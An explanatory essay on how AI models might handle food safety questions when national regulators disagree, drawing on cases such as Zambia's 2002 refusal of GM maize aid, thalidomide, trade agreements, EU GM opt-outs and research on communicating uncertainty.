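The health benefit of an aflatoxin limit depends heavily on who eats the food. JECFA estimated that aflatoxin is about 30 times as potent a cause of liver cancer in people who carry hepatitis B as in people who don't. The virus is common in much of West Africa and rare in western Europe, so the EU limit protects people who have relatively little to gain. Reducing exposure by the same amount in Ghana could save many more lives per million people.

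But a model wouldn't achieve that by quoting the EU limit to a woman buying groundnuts in Accra. She can't measure a few parts per billion, and rejecting everything that might exceed the limit could leave her with less to eat. Advice to throw out mouldy, shrivelled or discoloured nuts and keep the rest dry would help her more.

### Zambia's refusal of food aid

In 2002, drought and disease left nearly 13 million people in six southern African countries facing starvation, according to the UN's World Food Programme (WFP). About 2.4 million of them were in Zambia. The United States offered maize that could include genetically modified (GM) grain, which Americans had been eating for years. The EU had stopped approving new GM crops in 1998, and many European shoppers distrusted them.

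The government of Zambia's president, Levy Mwanawasa, held a national consultation on 12 August and refused the maize. It rejected 50,000 tons and ordered the grain out of the country, according to a report on ReliefWeb. The government cited risks to health and the environment, and said it would not let Zambians be used as guinea pigs just because they were hungry.

The political scientist Robert Paarlberg gives a commercial explanation. According to a University of Pittsburgh summary of his book, British supermarkets called Agriflora, a Zambian company that exported vegetables to Britain, and warned that its sales of organic baby corn would be in jeopardy if GM maize entered Zambia. Agriflora and other exporters then approached Zambia's president.

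Zambia was open about this motive. Third World Network lists the loss of European markets among the government's reasons, along with health and the contamination of local maize. Njoroge reported for the news site SciDev.Net that Zambia and Zimbabwe feared Europe would reject meat from animals fed on the crop.

The government's position on flour suggests that exports were not the whole explanation. Planting whole kernels could spread GM maize into local fields, but milling prevents this. Njoroge reported that both countries were at first willing to accept milled maize, which fits a fear for exports and local varieties. Zambia then hardened its position. The Western Producer's *Zambia refuses GM aid* (2002) quotes the head of the WFP as saying that Zambia was the only one of the six countries to refuse. *Feeding the famine* (Zerbe, 2004) counts four governments that rejected American aid over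 GM maize, but the other three were willing to take it in some form.

Fear for health explains Zambia's refusal of flour better than concern about the European market does. Coghlan (2003), in *Zambia's GM food fear traced to UK*, quotes a Zambian scientist who said the main reason was the British Medical Association's doubts about GM food. That is one person's account, but it matches what the government said. Exporters might have wanted a total refusal anyway, if they thought British supermarkets wouldn't distinguish flour from grain. The European market probably explains much of Zambia's early caution and less of its final decision.

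European opinion seems to have influenced Zambia both ways, though no European regulator had ordered it to refuse the maize or found that the maize was poisonous. Europeans could easily avoid GM food because they had plenty of other food. For a hungry family, the risk of eating the maize had to be weighed against the risk of having too little to eat. The WFP later brought in other food, so the choice wasn't simply GM maize or nothing, but according to the ReliefWeb report, the dispute made the food crisis worse.

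When Zambia refused genetically modified maize, supporters praised it for asserting its sovereignty and critics called the refusal irresponsible, according to the Mail & Guardian's *GM food refusal sets precedent* (2002). A model that applied the strictest standard to every user would have advised Zambians to refuse the maize regardless of what other food they had.

### When everyone makes the same mistake

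Suppose ten countries each have their own regulator, and each regulator has a 5% chance of wrongly approving a dangerous product. If their mistakes are independent, there is about a 40% chance that at least one country approves it, but only about one chance in ten trillion that all ten do. If all ten follow one regulator, there is a 5% chance that every country approves it.

The expected number of countries making the mistake is half a country per product in both cases. So following one regulator doesn't increase the average number of errors, but it makes them correlated. When the shared regulator is wrong, no country gets it right, and the mistake is harder to notice. Real regulators aren't independent. They often read the same manufacturers' studies, as they did for titanium dioxide, so ten of them give less protection than this calculation suggests.

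Thalidomide is the best-known case in which different national decisions mattered. A West German company began selling it as a sedative in 1957, and doctors also gave it to pregnant women for morning sickness. It harmed more than 10,000 babies worldwide, many born with missing or shortened limbs. The drug went on sale in Britain in 1958 and in Canada in 1961.

In the United States, Frances Kelsey of the FDA received the application for thalidomide in September 1960 and kept asking for better evidence. She still hadn't approved the drug when doctors linked it to birth defects in late 1961. The FDA counted 17 affected American births, some to women who had received samples the company gave to doctors.

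Most of the harm from thalidomide would have been avoided if every country had waited for the FDA, and many more American children would have been harmed if the United States had copied West Germany. The case supports following a strict regulator, but nobody knew in 1957 which country would get it right. Even Kelsey's first specific worry was nerve damage in adults, and she asked about pregnancy only later. Britain also had no agency that approved medicines before sale, so part of the difference came from having a regulator at all, rather than from how strict it was.

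Different national decisions also help only if governments learn from each other. Canada kept thalidomide on sale until March 1962, about three months after West Germany and Britain had withdrawn it.

Computer scientists have studied a similar problem called algorithmic monoculture, in which many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) shows that this can make decisions worse overall, even if the algorithm is more accurate than each decision-maker would be alone. Suppose two firms hire from the same pool of applicants. If they share a ranking, an applicant whom the algorithm underrates loses both chances, whereas a second firm making its own judgment might spot her. Each firm can gain by adopting the more accurate algorithm, even though the two together may then hire worse people.

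Part of this result doesn't apply to food. Firms compete for applicants, but any number of countries can follow the FDA's advice on pork. A second judgment is still valuable, though. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) argues that this favours using many algorithms instead of one, provided that the one is only about as good as each of the many. The argument is weaker if one regulator is much better than the rest. A country without toxicologists may do better to copy EFSA than to guess, even though it will also copy EFSA's mistakes.

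Models from different companies may not provide a second judgment either. *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) found in experiments that decision-making systems that shared training data were reliably more likely to fail the same people. Sharing a large pretrained model had mixed effects, depending on how developers adapted it. The American, French and Chinese models in the radiology study all leaned towards American guidelines. A user who checks one company's chatbot against another's could easily get the same regulator's opinion twice and take it for confirmation.

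### A regulator nobody can vote out

Choosing how much risk to accept is partly a political decision. Americans who think the FDA is too lax can vote for politicians who will change it, but a user in Kuala Lumpur can't. If a model applies the FDA's standard to her, it holds her to a risk policy that her own government didn't choose.

Some governments have agreed to accept another country's standards. Malaysia signed a trade agreement with the United States on 26 October 2025. CodeBlue's *Trade Deal Compels Malaysia To Accept US Food Safety, Agricultural Standards* (2025) reports that the agreement requires Malaysia to treat American food safety measures as meeting its import requirements. Malaysia must also adopt US residue limits for pesticides and veterinary drugs wherever it has none of its own. USTR's *The United States and Malaysia Reach an Agreement on Reciprocal Trade* adds that Malaysia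 will accept FDA marketing authorisations for medicines and medical devices.

The treaty's clause on residues makes one regulator's standard the default, but only where there are gaps. It wouldn't replace Malaysia's ractopamine limits, which follow Codex. It is less clear what would happen to American pork that meets the US limit for muscle, which is five times the Codex limit.

The agreement could also restrict whose standards Malaysia adopts later. *Agreement on Reciprocal Trade (ART)*, published by Malaysia's Ministry of Investment, Trade and Industry, bars Malaysia from deals with other countries if those deals include food safety measures "incompatible with U.S. or international standards". The Institute for Agriculture and Trade Policy, an advocacy group that opposes these agreements, counts nine of them. It says all nine have language on accepting the American food safety system and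 five have a clause like this one. Argentina's isn't among the five, but the text in the World Trade Institute's *Argentina* (2026) also limits commitments to third countries, so the count depends on which wording qualifies.

The institute overstates Malaysia's obligations when it says the agreements require countries to adopt US food safety standards. The food safety clauses mostly concern American imports, and Malaysian farmers would still be subject to Malaysian law. But Malaysia would give up its own inspections of American dairy plants, so the ministry's assurance that the agreement aligns standards "without compromising national laws or sovereignty" is also hard to accept.

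Malaysia agreed under the threat of tariffs, which makes its consent less convincing, but its politicians can still resist. The agreement was unratified in June 2026, according to The Star's *Malaysia-US trade rises 10.1% despite unratified pact, Johari tells Parliament* (2026), and The Star's *Anwar, govt apply to strike out MPs' suit over US tariff deal* (2026) reports that five opposition MPs had taken the government to court over it. American leverage has also changed. The US Supreme Court struck down some of the tariffs in February, and Free Malaysia Today's *Trump administration set to unveil new tariffs after excess industrial capacity probe* (2026) says Washington was preparing duties to replace part of them.

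Britain plans to keep its food rules in line with the EU's, including rules the EU hasn't written yet, under a draft agreement announced on 20 November 2026. *UK–EU SPS and ETS agreements* (Fella, 2026) explains that Britain could contribute while the EU drafts rules but would have no vote on them. The House of Lords European Affairs Committee's *Dynamic alignment* (2026) says the agreement might give Parliament at least 780 pieces of EU law to examine each year.

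In return, Britain would get easier trade. The government expects agricultural exports to the EU to rise by 16% (Harvey, 2026, *UK-EU SPS agreement*). Britain could also leave the agreement, though leaving in the first ten years would normally mean paying the EU's costs of restoring border checks. So a democracy can reasonably choose to follow someone else's regulator, but a chatbot's users haven't made that choice, and the developer gets most of the benefit of testing against only one standard.

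Defaulting to one regulator's standard is much less serious than a treaty because advice doesn't bind anyone. A user who gets the FDA's view from a chatbot can ignore it, ask for another or eat what she likes. But this reasoning holds only if the answer identifies whose standard it uses. If the answer is just "safe", she doesn't know that it reflects a foreign regulator's policy choice, which she could reject.

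Advice can also have effects without being legally binding. The supermarkets that reportedly telephoned Agriflora had no legal power over Zambia, but they could stop buying its baby corn. If hundreds of millions of shoppers heard the same regulator's opinion from their chatbots, food companies would have a commercial reason to follow that regulator even in countries where it has no authority. Naming the regulator would let users discount its opinion, but an importer in Kuala Lumpur would still need to know what Malaysian law requires.

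## What happens when each country gets its own answer?

Localization, or answering by the standard of the relevant place, would give the importer in Kuala Lumpur the Malaysian rule she needs. But a model can localize its answer to different degrees, and some are much easier to defend than others.

Suppose a woman in Lyon and her cousin in Chicago both ask about titanium dioxide, a white pigment that the EU bans in food and the United States allows. The model could tell each woman her local rule. It could also base its advice on that rule, telling the woman in Lyon to avoid the pigment and her cousin not to worry. Or it could change its factual claims, and tell only the woman in Lyon that the pigment damages DNA.

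A model can accurately report different rules in different countries, but if it changes the facts, it misinforms someone. It is harder to say whether its advice should differ by country.

### Local advice

Official advice on alcohol differs between countries even though the authorities have read much the same research. Britain's chief medical officers advise people to drink no more than 14 units (112 grams of alcohol) a week. In 2023 the Canadian Centre on Substance Use and Addiction put the limit for low risk at two Canadian drinks a week, or about 27 grams. A woman who drank up to the British limit in London and then moved to Toronto would have to cut her drinking by about three-quarters to follow the Canadian advice.

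Most of the gap between the British and Canadian drinking limits comes from the level of risk each body chose to call low. The British limit corresponds to roughly a 1% lifetime chance of dying from drinking, and the Canadian limit to about 0.1%. At a 1% risk, the Canadian limit would be about six drinks, or 81 grams of alcohol.

The best reason to base the advice on the Canadian limit is that her doctor and local public health campaigns will probably use it too. But moving didn't change her body, and she may not share Canada's view of an acceptable risk. A model could start with the Canadian limit and tell her what risk it represents. She could then keep to the British one if she preferred.

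Some advice should vary by location because the facts vary. For example, tap water is safe to drink in some towns but not in others, so a model that gave everyone the same answer would be wrong for some of them.

### One assessment, many decisions

Under the EU's rules on growing genetically modified (GM) crops, member countries share a scientific assessment but can set different policies. The EU reached this arrangement after years in which governments had to justify national bans as safety measures.

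A GM crop needs an EU-wide risk assessment, and once the EU has authorised it, member states can't normally obstruct its sale. *Directive (EU) 2015/412*, a set of European Commission slides by Brégeon, describes an exception called a safeguard clause. It let a country provisionally restrict an authorised crop if the country had new information about the risk or a reassessment of old information. Between 1997 and 2000, Austria, France, Germany, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg adopted nine such bans.

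In 2003, the United States, Canada and Argentina challenged the bans and the EU's halt to new approvals at the WTO. The panel in the case, *EC–Biotech*, found in 2006 that the EU had in effect suspended approvals from June 1999 to August 2003, which broke its duty to handle applications without undue delay.

The panel also ruled against all nine bans. The EU's own scientific committees had assessed the crops, reviewed the evidence the six governments submitted, and seen no reason to change their conclusions. The governments therefore couldn't claim that there was too little evidence for a risk assessment, and the existing assessments didn't support their bans. The panel did not decide whether GM crops are safe, and nobody appealed.

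The ruling didn't end the opposition. EU ministers repeatedly voted down proposals to make Austria lift its bans. France's highest administrative court struck down French bans on a maize called MON810 in 2011 and 2013, and the government imposed a new ban each time.

In March 2015 the EU gave governments another way to refuse genetically modified crops. The preamble of the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2015/412* (2015) describes the safeguard bans and acknowledges that national concerns were not only about safety, though it doesn't mention the WTO case. Latvia's agriculture minister, quoted by the Council of the European Union (2015), said the new rules respected "citizens' and farmers' preferences".

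The easier way for a country to opt out is to ask, while an application is pending, that the authorisation leave out its territory. The Commission passes the request to the company, and the exclusion takes effect unless the company objects within 30 days. The directive doesn't require the country to give a reason.

If the company objects, or the country made no request, the country can still adopt its own ban on cultivation. It must cite compelling grounds, such as land use, farm policy, economic effects or keeping GM material out of other products. It must also send the Commission a draft and wait 75 days for non-binding comments. The grounds may "in no case" conflict with the EU's environmental risk assessment, and the ban can't stop authorised GM products from being sold.

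By the October 2015 deadline for existing authorisations and applications, 17 of the 28 member states had asked to exclude their whole territory. Belgium had asked on behalf of Wallonia, and the United Kingdom on behalf of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. *National prohibitions*, from Germany's food safety office (BVL), reports that Germany made the request for every pending application, all of them for maize, and that no applicant objected.

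A model could handle questions about GM maize in the same way. A farmer in Bavaria and a farmer in Aragon should get different answers about whether they may plant MON810, but the same answer about whether it is safe to eat. The model shouldn't infer from Germany's opt-out that Germany found the maize dangerous, since a country can opt out without such a finding.

But a government that sincerely doubts the EU's assessment can't base a ban under the directive on that doubt, so it may present a scientific worry as land-use policy. In the hormone dispute, WTO law may have encouraged the opposite, which was to present a public preference as science. The directive also didn't stop governments from fighting over EU-wide authorisation. In 2017 national representatives failed to agree on authorising two more maize varieties, and some of the countries that voted against had already opted out of growing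 them.

### OpenAI's policy

OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (6 February 2026) makes a similar distinction for ChatGPT. Localization may affect language or tone but not the "substance or balance of facts presented". If ChatGPT omits something because of a legal requirement, it must disclose in each response the type of information removed and the reason, though not the information itself. It must also identify anything it has added.

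The policy rules out changing the facts but allows a model to report local law, since what French law says is itself a fact. Its effect on advice is less clear. OpenAI also writes that AI should reflect local "cultural norms and values", and how much doubt to accept about a pigment's safety is arguably a question of values. But if the woman in Lyon heard only EFSA's view and her cousin heard only the FDA's, the balance of facts would differ even if every sentence were true. On a strict reading of the policy, both should get the same evidence, whichever rule the answer starts with.

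These commitments cover products that OpenAI offers directly to consumers. The Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025) encourages outside developers and the administrators of organisations' ChatGPT subscriptions to follow the same principles, but doesn't require them to. That could matter in Estonia, where OpenAI is piloting a localized ChatGPT for students, because the pilot is part of ChatGPT Edu, a version for educational institutions.

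PCWPlus' *Ingyenes ChatGPT hozzáférést biztosít húszezer diáknak Észtország*, a Hungarian report citing The Wall Street Journal, says that nearly 20,000 Estonian students in grades 10 and 11 received free access to ChatGPT. OpenAI says the localized version incorporates local curricula and teaching methods. *Un ChatGPT que fa preguntes, l'estratègia d'Estònia per integrar la IA* (Fàbregas Gomis, 2026) describes a ChatGPT that asks students questions. AI Leap, which organises the program, has also published an overview of an independent risk analysis by the University of Tartu, which covers the software, school culture, data use and the role of technology companies.

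This is a mild form of localization. A chatbot can ask a student questions instead of giving her the answer without changing the facts it teaches. We can therefore learn little from the pilot about what would happen if a government wanted its own version of the evidence on a food. Such requests may become more likely as OpenAI works with more governments. In November 2026, it announced a partnership with Chile's government to support the use of AI in public administration and train civil servants.

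### Finding the right place

Before a model can localize an answer, it has to work out which place matters, and that is often not where the user is.

| Question | Place that matters |
|---|---|
| May my shop in Lyon sell these sweets? | France, where the sale happens |
| May I take my Adderall on holiday to Tokyo? | Japan, which prohibits this stimulant |
| Could the sweets my aunt sent from Ohio contain titanium dioxide? | The United States, where she bought them |
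| Does titanium dioxide harm people? | None |

A model told only that the user was in Lyon would get the question about the aunt's sweets wrong, because it would answer as if the sweets met EU rules. Imported food bought online raises the same problem.

Even the user's location can be hard to determine. A Polish nurse in Oslo may write in Polish and pay with a Polish bank card, but the food she buys there is subject to Norwegian rules. A traveller's phone may connect through her home network, so she appears to be at home. Other people hide their location with a VPN, which routes their traffic through another country, and some of them have good reason to fear their government. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) acknowledges that a model "rarely knows the user's full situation".

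If a system guesses the country correctly 95% of the time, one answer in 20 applies the wrong country's rule. These errors fall mostly on migrants and travellers, who are the least likely to know the right rule. Wang and Suresh advise asking which country applies, or naming the assumed country at the start, and either would let the nurse correct a wrong guess. The model needs only the country's name, and asking for it is much less intrusive than tracking her phone.

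### The country or the person?

A model could tailor its answer to the right country and still give dangerous advice because it ignored something about the user. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026), in *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?*, studied this using 15,555 health conversations from chat histories donated by 1,252 ChatGPT users they recruited in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored the safety of the answers from 1 to 7, and the researchers counted 3 or below as high-risk. The high-risk share ranged from 20.6% in Nigeria to 26.3% in Pakistan.

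In 5,657 of these conversations, the user had revealed something relevant in an earlier chat, such as a chronic illness. The researchers had Gemini rescore these answers with that history included. The high-risk share rose by 13 to 17 percentage points in every country, and about a quarter of the answers that had seemed safe were rated high-risk for the person who asked. Ratings of fitness advice changed the most. Fasting or lifting heavy weights is fine for most healthy adults but can be dangerous for someone with an ulcer or a history of surgery.

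These results suggest that personal circumstances matter at least as much as the country, but the comparison is rough. Among the 5,657 conversations, the high-risk share differed by 12 percentage points between Brazil and Nigeria before Gemini was given any history. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella also applied one scoring rule everywhere, so they couldn't have detected an answer that met Nigerian standards but not Brazilian ones. And a scoring model given a list of someone's illnesses may mark any answer down. The researchers' manual check of the high-risk labels seems to cover only the scores given without the history.

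A person's country also affects their circumstances. "See a doctor tomorrow" is good advice in a city with a free clinic, but not much use to someone who lives a day's journey from one. Still, if a model can ask only one question before answering "Is this safe for me?", a question about the user's health will usually be more informative than one about their country. Asking about the country is more useful when the user wants to know "May I sell this?"

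The drawback of using a person's history is that the company has to keep and process sensitive information. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella suggest profiles that stay on the user's device, expire, or remain under her control.

### Models that act

An agent is a model that carries out tasks such as ordering supplies. Its order has to name an ingredient, so it can't just explain that regulators disagree. What the agent may order usually depends on the importing country's rules. US law lets companies export food that breaks domestic rules, provided the food meets the buyer's specifications, complies with the destination's law, carries an export label and stays off the US market.

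Importing governments have begun to use AI for such checks themselves. Free Press Journal's *Abu Dhabi Signs Four OpenAI Deals, Starts Pilot Toward An 'AI-Native' Government* describes a pilot, reported in November 2026, that converts regulations into a form AI systems can read, starting with food imports. The system links each assessment to the regulation behind it, so the officials who make the final decision can check whether it applied the right rule.

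Under mutual recognition, goods that are lawful where they were made can be sold elsewhere without meeting the importing country's product rules. The principle comes from a 1979 ruling of the European Court of Justice on Cassis de Dijon, a French blackcurrant liqueur with 15% to 20% alcohol. Germany required fruit liqueurs to contain at least 25%, so a German company couldn't sell Cassis de Dijon there.

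Germany defended its minimum partly on health grounds, arguing that weak drinks could build a tolerance for alcohol more easily than strong ones. The court rejected this argument because Germans could already buy many weak drinks and often diluted strong ones. It ruled that Germany had no good reason to exclude a liqueur that was lawfully made and sold in France.

Under mutual recognition, an agent doesn't have to compare every national recipe rule in Europe. But the court accepted that a country can still keep a product out if protecting public health or consumers requires it. An agent also can't rely on mutual recognition where the EU has a common rule, as it does for food additives, or for trade with countries outside the arrangement.

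Suppose a confectioner in Ohio asks an agent to order a white colouring for mints that she will sell in the United States and the EU. The agent could work through the order like this:

1. It rules out titanium dioxide for a single recipe, because of the EU ban.
2. It looks for a colouring that both markets allow. Calcium carbonate, the main component of chalk, qualifies. American rules permit it in candies and mints, and the EU lists it as E170.
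3. It checks whether the substitute will work. Calcium carbonate scatters light less well, so the mints would need more of it, and acid dissolves it. That should be fine for mints but could ruin a sour sweet.
4. It gives the confectioner the choice between one recipe with calcium carbonate and two recipes, with titanium dioxide only in the American mints. Two recipes mean separate stock and a risk of shipping the wrong box to Europe.
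5. It places the order once she has chosen, and records which rules it checked and when.

The agent shouldn't skip the fourth step, even though one recipe is simpler. If it silently chose calcium carbonate, Americans would get mints made to the European rule even though the confectioner never decided that. Companies often make this choice deliberately because one product line is cheaper, and the legal scholar Anu Bradford calls the resulting spread of European rules the Brussels effect. If agents made it by default for thousands of companies, the rules of the strictest large market would determine the recipe everywhere, even where governments had decided differently.

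Asking first also fits the rules for agents that OpenAI added to its Model Spec in September 2025. An agent should stay within the scope the user has agreed to, and minimise and disclose actions it can't reverse. The rule about irreversible actions is relevant here because returning several tonnes of the wrong pigment would be expensive.

### When a government wants silence

Country-specific answers become dangerous when a government uses them to hide a risk. In 2008, infant formula containing melamine, an industrial chemical that made watered-down milk seem richer in protein, sickened about 300,000 babies in China and killed six. The dairy company Sanlu told officials in the city of Shijiazhuang on 2 August, but the public learned of it only in September, after the Beijing Olympics. A model that followed the official position would have reassured parents in the meantime. Zhao Lianhai, whose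 son fell ill, organised other parents, and in 2010 a court sentenced him to two and a half years in prison.

Democracies can also discourage warnings. A 1995 Texas law lets food producers sue people who knowingly spread false claims that a perishable food is unsafe. Cattle ranchers used it to sue Oprah Winfrey over a 1996 television episode that discussed mad cow disease. They lost, but someone with less money for lawyers might have kept quiet.

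Some legal limits on what a model says are reasonable, however. EU law bars food sellers from claiming that a yoghurt prevents colds unless regulators have authorised the claim. If a supermarket's chatbot leaves such a claim out, its customers lose very little. An omission is much more serious if it leaves someone exposed to a danger they could have avoided.

OpenAI's exception for legal compliance could allow either kind of law to change how its models behave. Localization normally can't override the Model Spec's binding rules, but it can where the law requires it. OpenAI limits the exception by saying that its models will still provide safety-critical information where its basic principles require it, and that every response must flag anything left out for legal reasons.

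The flag can protect users even when the model withholds the information itself. If a chatbot had told parents in August 2008 that it was leaving out information about infant formula for legal reasons, many would have switched brands. But a government that wanted to hide the danger would probably ban the flag too, and the Model Spec doesn't explain what OpenAI would do then. The company could break the law, withdraw the product or drop the flag. The model could also refuse all questions about formula, which would at least avoid false reassurance.

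If a company withdrew its model, people would also lose its ordinary advice on fevers and spoiled food. The company could reasonably stay if users can see that something is missing from the model's answers. Otherwise, they may take the model's silence as a sign that the formula is safe, and the company would do less harm by leaving.

Outsiders can check for hidden omissions by asking the same factual question from several countries. The answers will differ where the laws do, but an answer that leaves out evidence given elsewhere should include a notice. If a model warned parents in Auckland about a brand of infant formula but not parents in Shijiazhuang, the developer would have to explain why.

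## Does telling people that regulators disagree inform them or confuse them?

A model can also mislead without any government asking it to, by giving one regulator's answer without saying that others disagree. Suppose a mother asks whether the white icing on a birthday cake is safe, and the model says yes. She may never learn that European experts could not rule out that the icing's white pigment damages DNA, so she can't weigh that doubt herself. Or she may hear about the European ban from a friend and wonder what else the model left out.

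The other side worries that people hear "regulators disagree" as "nobody knows" or "it's dangerous", and might then avoid harmless food or stop listening to health advice altogether. Both sides are predicting how people react, and researchers have tested several of these predictions.

### Admitting doubt about a number

*The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) provides the most reassuring evidence. In four online experiments, a total of 4,249 participants read short news-style texts containing a statistic, such as the number of unemployed people in Britain. Some saw only the estimate of 1,484,000. Others also saw a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, or read that the figure could be somewhat higher or lower.

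The table shows the pooled effects compared with giving no uncertainty, measured in Cohen's *d*, which expresses a difference in standard deviations. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

| What people rated | Effect of a numerical range | Effect of a verbal statement |
|---|---|---|
| How uncertain the number seemed | +0.43 | +0.88 |
| Trust in the number | −0.15 | −0.55 |
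| Trust in the source | −0.03 | −0.21 |

People noticed the range and trusted the number slightly less, which is a sensible response to learning that it is imprecise. Their trust in the people who produced it barely changed. Describing the uncertainty in a vague sentence reduced trust more than the range did. In one experiment on migration figures, a contested subject in Britain, people who disliked immigration reacted to the uncertainty much as everyone else did.

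The team then ran a field test on the BBC News website with 1,531 readers of an article about unemployment. Adding "between 3.7% and 4.1%" to a rate of 3.9% made the figure seem a little less certain (*d* = 0.19) but did not measurably reduce trust in the figure or in the statisticians. *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) found much the same with COVID-19 statistics and 10,519 participants.

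These are averages, and some people react badly. An earlier review, *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, describes studies in which 25% to 49% of participants took a range as a sign of honesty and competence, while 8% to 20% took it to mean the opposite. In small focus groups about breast screening, a range around the estimated benefit confused women with less education and lowered their trust in the information.

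Precise caveats seem better than vague ones, and "There is some uncertainty about this additive" is probably the worst wording a model could use. But a model can't give a numerical range for titanium dioxide, so it has to be precise in words, for example by saying which experiments are missing. These studies tested only vague verbal statements, so they can't show whether specific ones would do better.

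### When two sources conflict

A range from one statistics office also differs from a dispute between two agencies. Zhu, Shou and colleagues (2025) tested ranges and disagreements separately in *Conflictive Uncertainty*. They asked 100 adults in the United States and Britain to imagine decisions such as buying a new medicine, with advice from two online bloggers. In one group, both bloggers said the medicine helped 30% to 70% of patients. In the other, one blogger said 30% and the other 70%.

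Both groups faced the same spread of possible outcomes, but the second group found the bloggers much less credible. Across four kinds of decision, credibility ratings averaged 24 out of 100 for bloggers who conflicted and 41 for bloggers who agreed on a vague range, with *d* about 0.8 for each kind. People also found the choice itself less attractive when the advice conflicted, treating it as equivalent to a known 38% chance of success, compared with 45% for the vague advice.

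A second experiment, with 195 people, varied who the sources were. Doctors' credibility also fell when they contradicted each other, from 62 to 51. They still scored about as well as sources who agreed but had no stated occupation (49), and far better than politicians who contradicted each other (26).

In a third experiment, with 240 people, half learned that the conflicting sources were doctors only after rating them. The average rating then rose from 39 to 55. A model that presents a disagreement between regulators can get the same benefit by saying who they are and what makes them competent, which "some experts say" leaves out. This won't fully offset the effect of the disagreement, though, since the doctors in the second experiment would still have been rated higher if they had agreed.

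The evidence from news about diet is more worrying. Rebekah Nagler's survey, *Adverse outcomes associated with media exposure to contradictory nutrition messages* (2013), found that Americans who had seen more conflicting reports about foods such as wine, fish and coffee were more confused about what to eat and more likely to think that nutrition scientists keep changing their minds. Of the 631 people surveyed, 72% reported medium or high exposure, according to InSight+ (2014). But a survey taken at one moment can't show whether the exposure or the confusion came first, and people who are already confused may notice contradictions more.

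Later researchers tested the effects of conflicting news by randomly assigning articles to American adults and analysing answers from 901 of them. People who read one article criticising low-carbohydrate diets and another criticising low-fat diets scored 3.15 on a five-point confusion scale, compared with 2.85 for people who read two articles criticising low-fat diets. The first group also had a lower opinion of nutrition science than people who read about smoking and sunburn or read nothing.

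Conflicting health information may also make people doubt advice that nobody disputes. In a later experiment by Nagler's team, described by the University of Minnesota, people who had first seen conflicting information were more resistant to campaign advertisements for widely recommended habits. If that holds for chatbots, an answer that dwells on a disagreement over icing could make someone less willing to accept advice to eat vegetables.

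These experiments mostly imitate news coverage, which leaves readers to reconcile the stories themselves. The two diet articles did not explain why the findings differed. A model can explain that one agency counted experiments the other excluded, or that the two agencies require different amounts of proof. That ought to reduce confusion, but it has not been shown to do so.

The source of the conflicting advice may also matter. Vijaykumar, McNeill and Simpson (2021) surveyed 676 people in Britain for *Associations between conflicting nutrition information, nutrition confusion and backlash*. Conflicting advice from health professionals was associated with more hostility to nutrition advice, while conflicting advice on social media and health websites was associated with less. Perhaps people expect disagreement from websites but not from doctors. It is unclear whether they expect a chatbot to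 behave like a website or like a doctor.

### Equal space for unequal sides

Journalists call it false balance when a report gives two sides similar weight even though nearly all the evidence supports one. Koehler (2016), in *Can Journalistic “False Balance” Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?*, found that stating how many experts are on each side isn't enough to correct this.

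In his first set of experiments, people saw how many critics had given a film good, mixed or bad reviews, and then estimated its overall score. Some of them also read one line from the best review and one from the worst. Those people distinguished less between acclaimed and mediocre films, although they saw the same counts as everyone else. The effect was modest in the first two versions (*d* = 0.29 with 184 people and 0.35 with 275). It was larger in the third, where participants had to rate the quotations and so couldn't skip them (*d* = 0.59 with 281 people).

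The second study showed 393 people the views of a panel of economists. 93% of the panel agreed that a carbon tax would cut emissions more cheaply than fuel economy rules, and 2% disagreed. When participants also read one comment from each side, they perceived less agreement among the economists, even though the percentages were on the same screen. They were also less inclined to think that the experts agreed enough to guide government policy. The effect on perceived agreement was small, accounting for about 3% of the variation that other factors didn't explain, and it appeared mainly on questions where the economists were nearly unanimous.

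Films and carbon taxes are very different from food additives, but research on climate change has found a similar effect. In three experiments described by Imundo (2021), contrarian views lowered people's estimates of how much experts agreed, even when the consensus view appeared alongside them. Reminding people of the consensus helped. David Rapp, the other researcher, told Northwestern University (2022) that if you remind people of it, "they take that up and they use it", though Koehler's results suggest that they don't use it fully.

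If a model gave the CDC and the American Academy of Pediatrics a paragraph each on autism, the same effect would probably make the question look more open than it is, even if the model noted that most researchers side with the academy. Giving the CDC's claim a single sentence would better fit the evidence and OpenAI's rule on objectivity.

Titanium dioxide is a harder case. Reporting the split as four regulators to one would exaggerate the consensus, because the four reviews overlap, but giving EFSA and Health Canada a paragraph each might understate it. A model can avoid both errors by describing the information that the later reviews had and EFSA lacked.

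### What food labels have shown

Governments have been telling shoppers about contested ingredients for decades. In July 2016, Vermont began requiring labels on food made with genetically engineered ingredients. Opponents had warned that shoppers would read the label as a sign of danger.

*Mandatory labels can improve attitudes toward genetically engineered food* (Kolodinsky and Lusk, 2018) compared the change in Vermonters' opinions with the change in the rest of the country, a method called difference-in-differences, and estimated that the labels reduced opposition by 19%. The Alliance for Science (2018), a Cornell University group that promotes agricultural biotechnology, reported that the data covered over 7,800 consumers from 2014 to 2017 and that opposition fell in Vermont while it kept rising nationally.

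The result is encouraging but less solid than it sounds. The method assumes that Vermont would otherwise have followed the national trend, and Vermont was the only state with such labels, so anything else that happened there could have contributed. Purdue University's *Labeling decreases opposition to genetically engineered food* (2018) also explains that Vermonters rated how far they supported or opposed GE food, while the national sample rated how concerned they were about it. These ratings are not directly comparable, because a person can oppose GE food without being concerned about it.

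Vermont's labels didn't cause the alarm that people had predicted. Lusk had shared that fear before he saw the data. One plausible explanation is that a plain label gives people a sense of control, since anyone who minds can buy something else. But shoppers learned from the label only how the food was made. They might have worried more if they had read that authorities disagreed about whether it was safe.

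Warnings have worked less well in California. Under Proposition 65, which voters passed in 1986, businesses must warn people before exposing them to any of about 900 chemicals that the state lists as causing cancer or reproductive harm. For carcinogens, a warning is generally required once the exposure would cause one extra case of cancer among 100,000 people exposed for 70 years. Private citizens can sue companies that fail to warn and keep part of the penalty, but nobody gets sued for warning unnecessarily. Companies therefore put warnings on nearly everything, and critics say shoppers have learned to ignore them.

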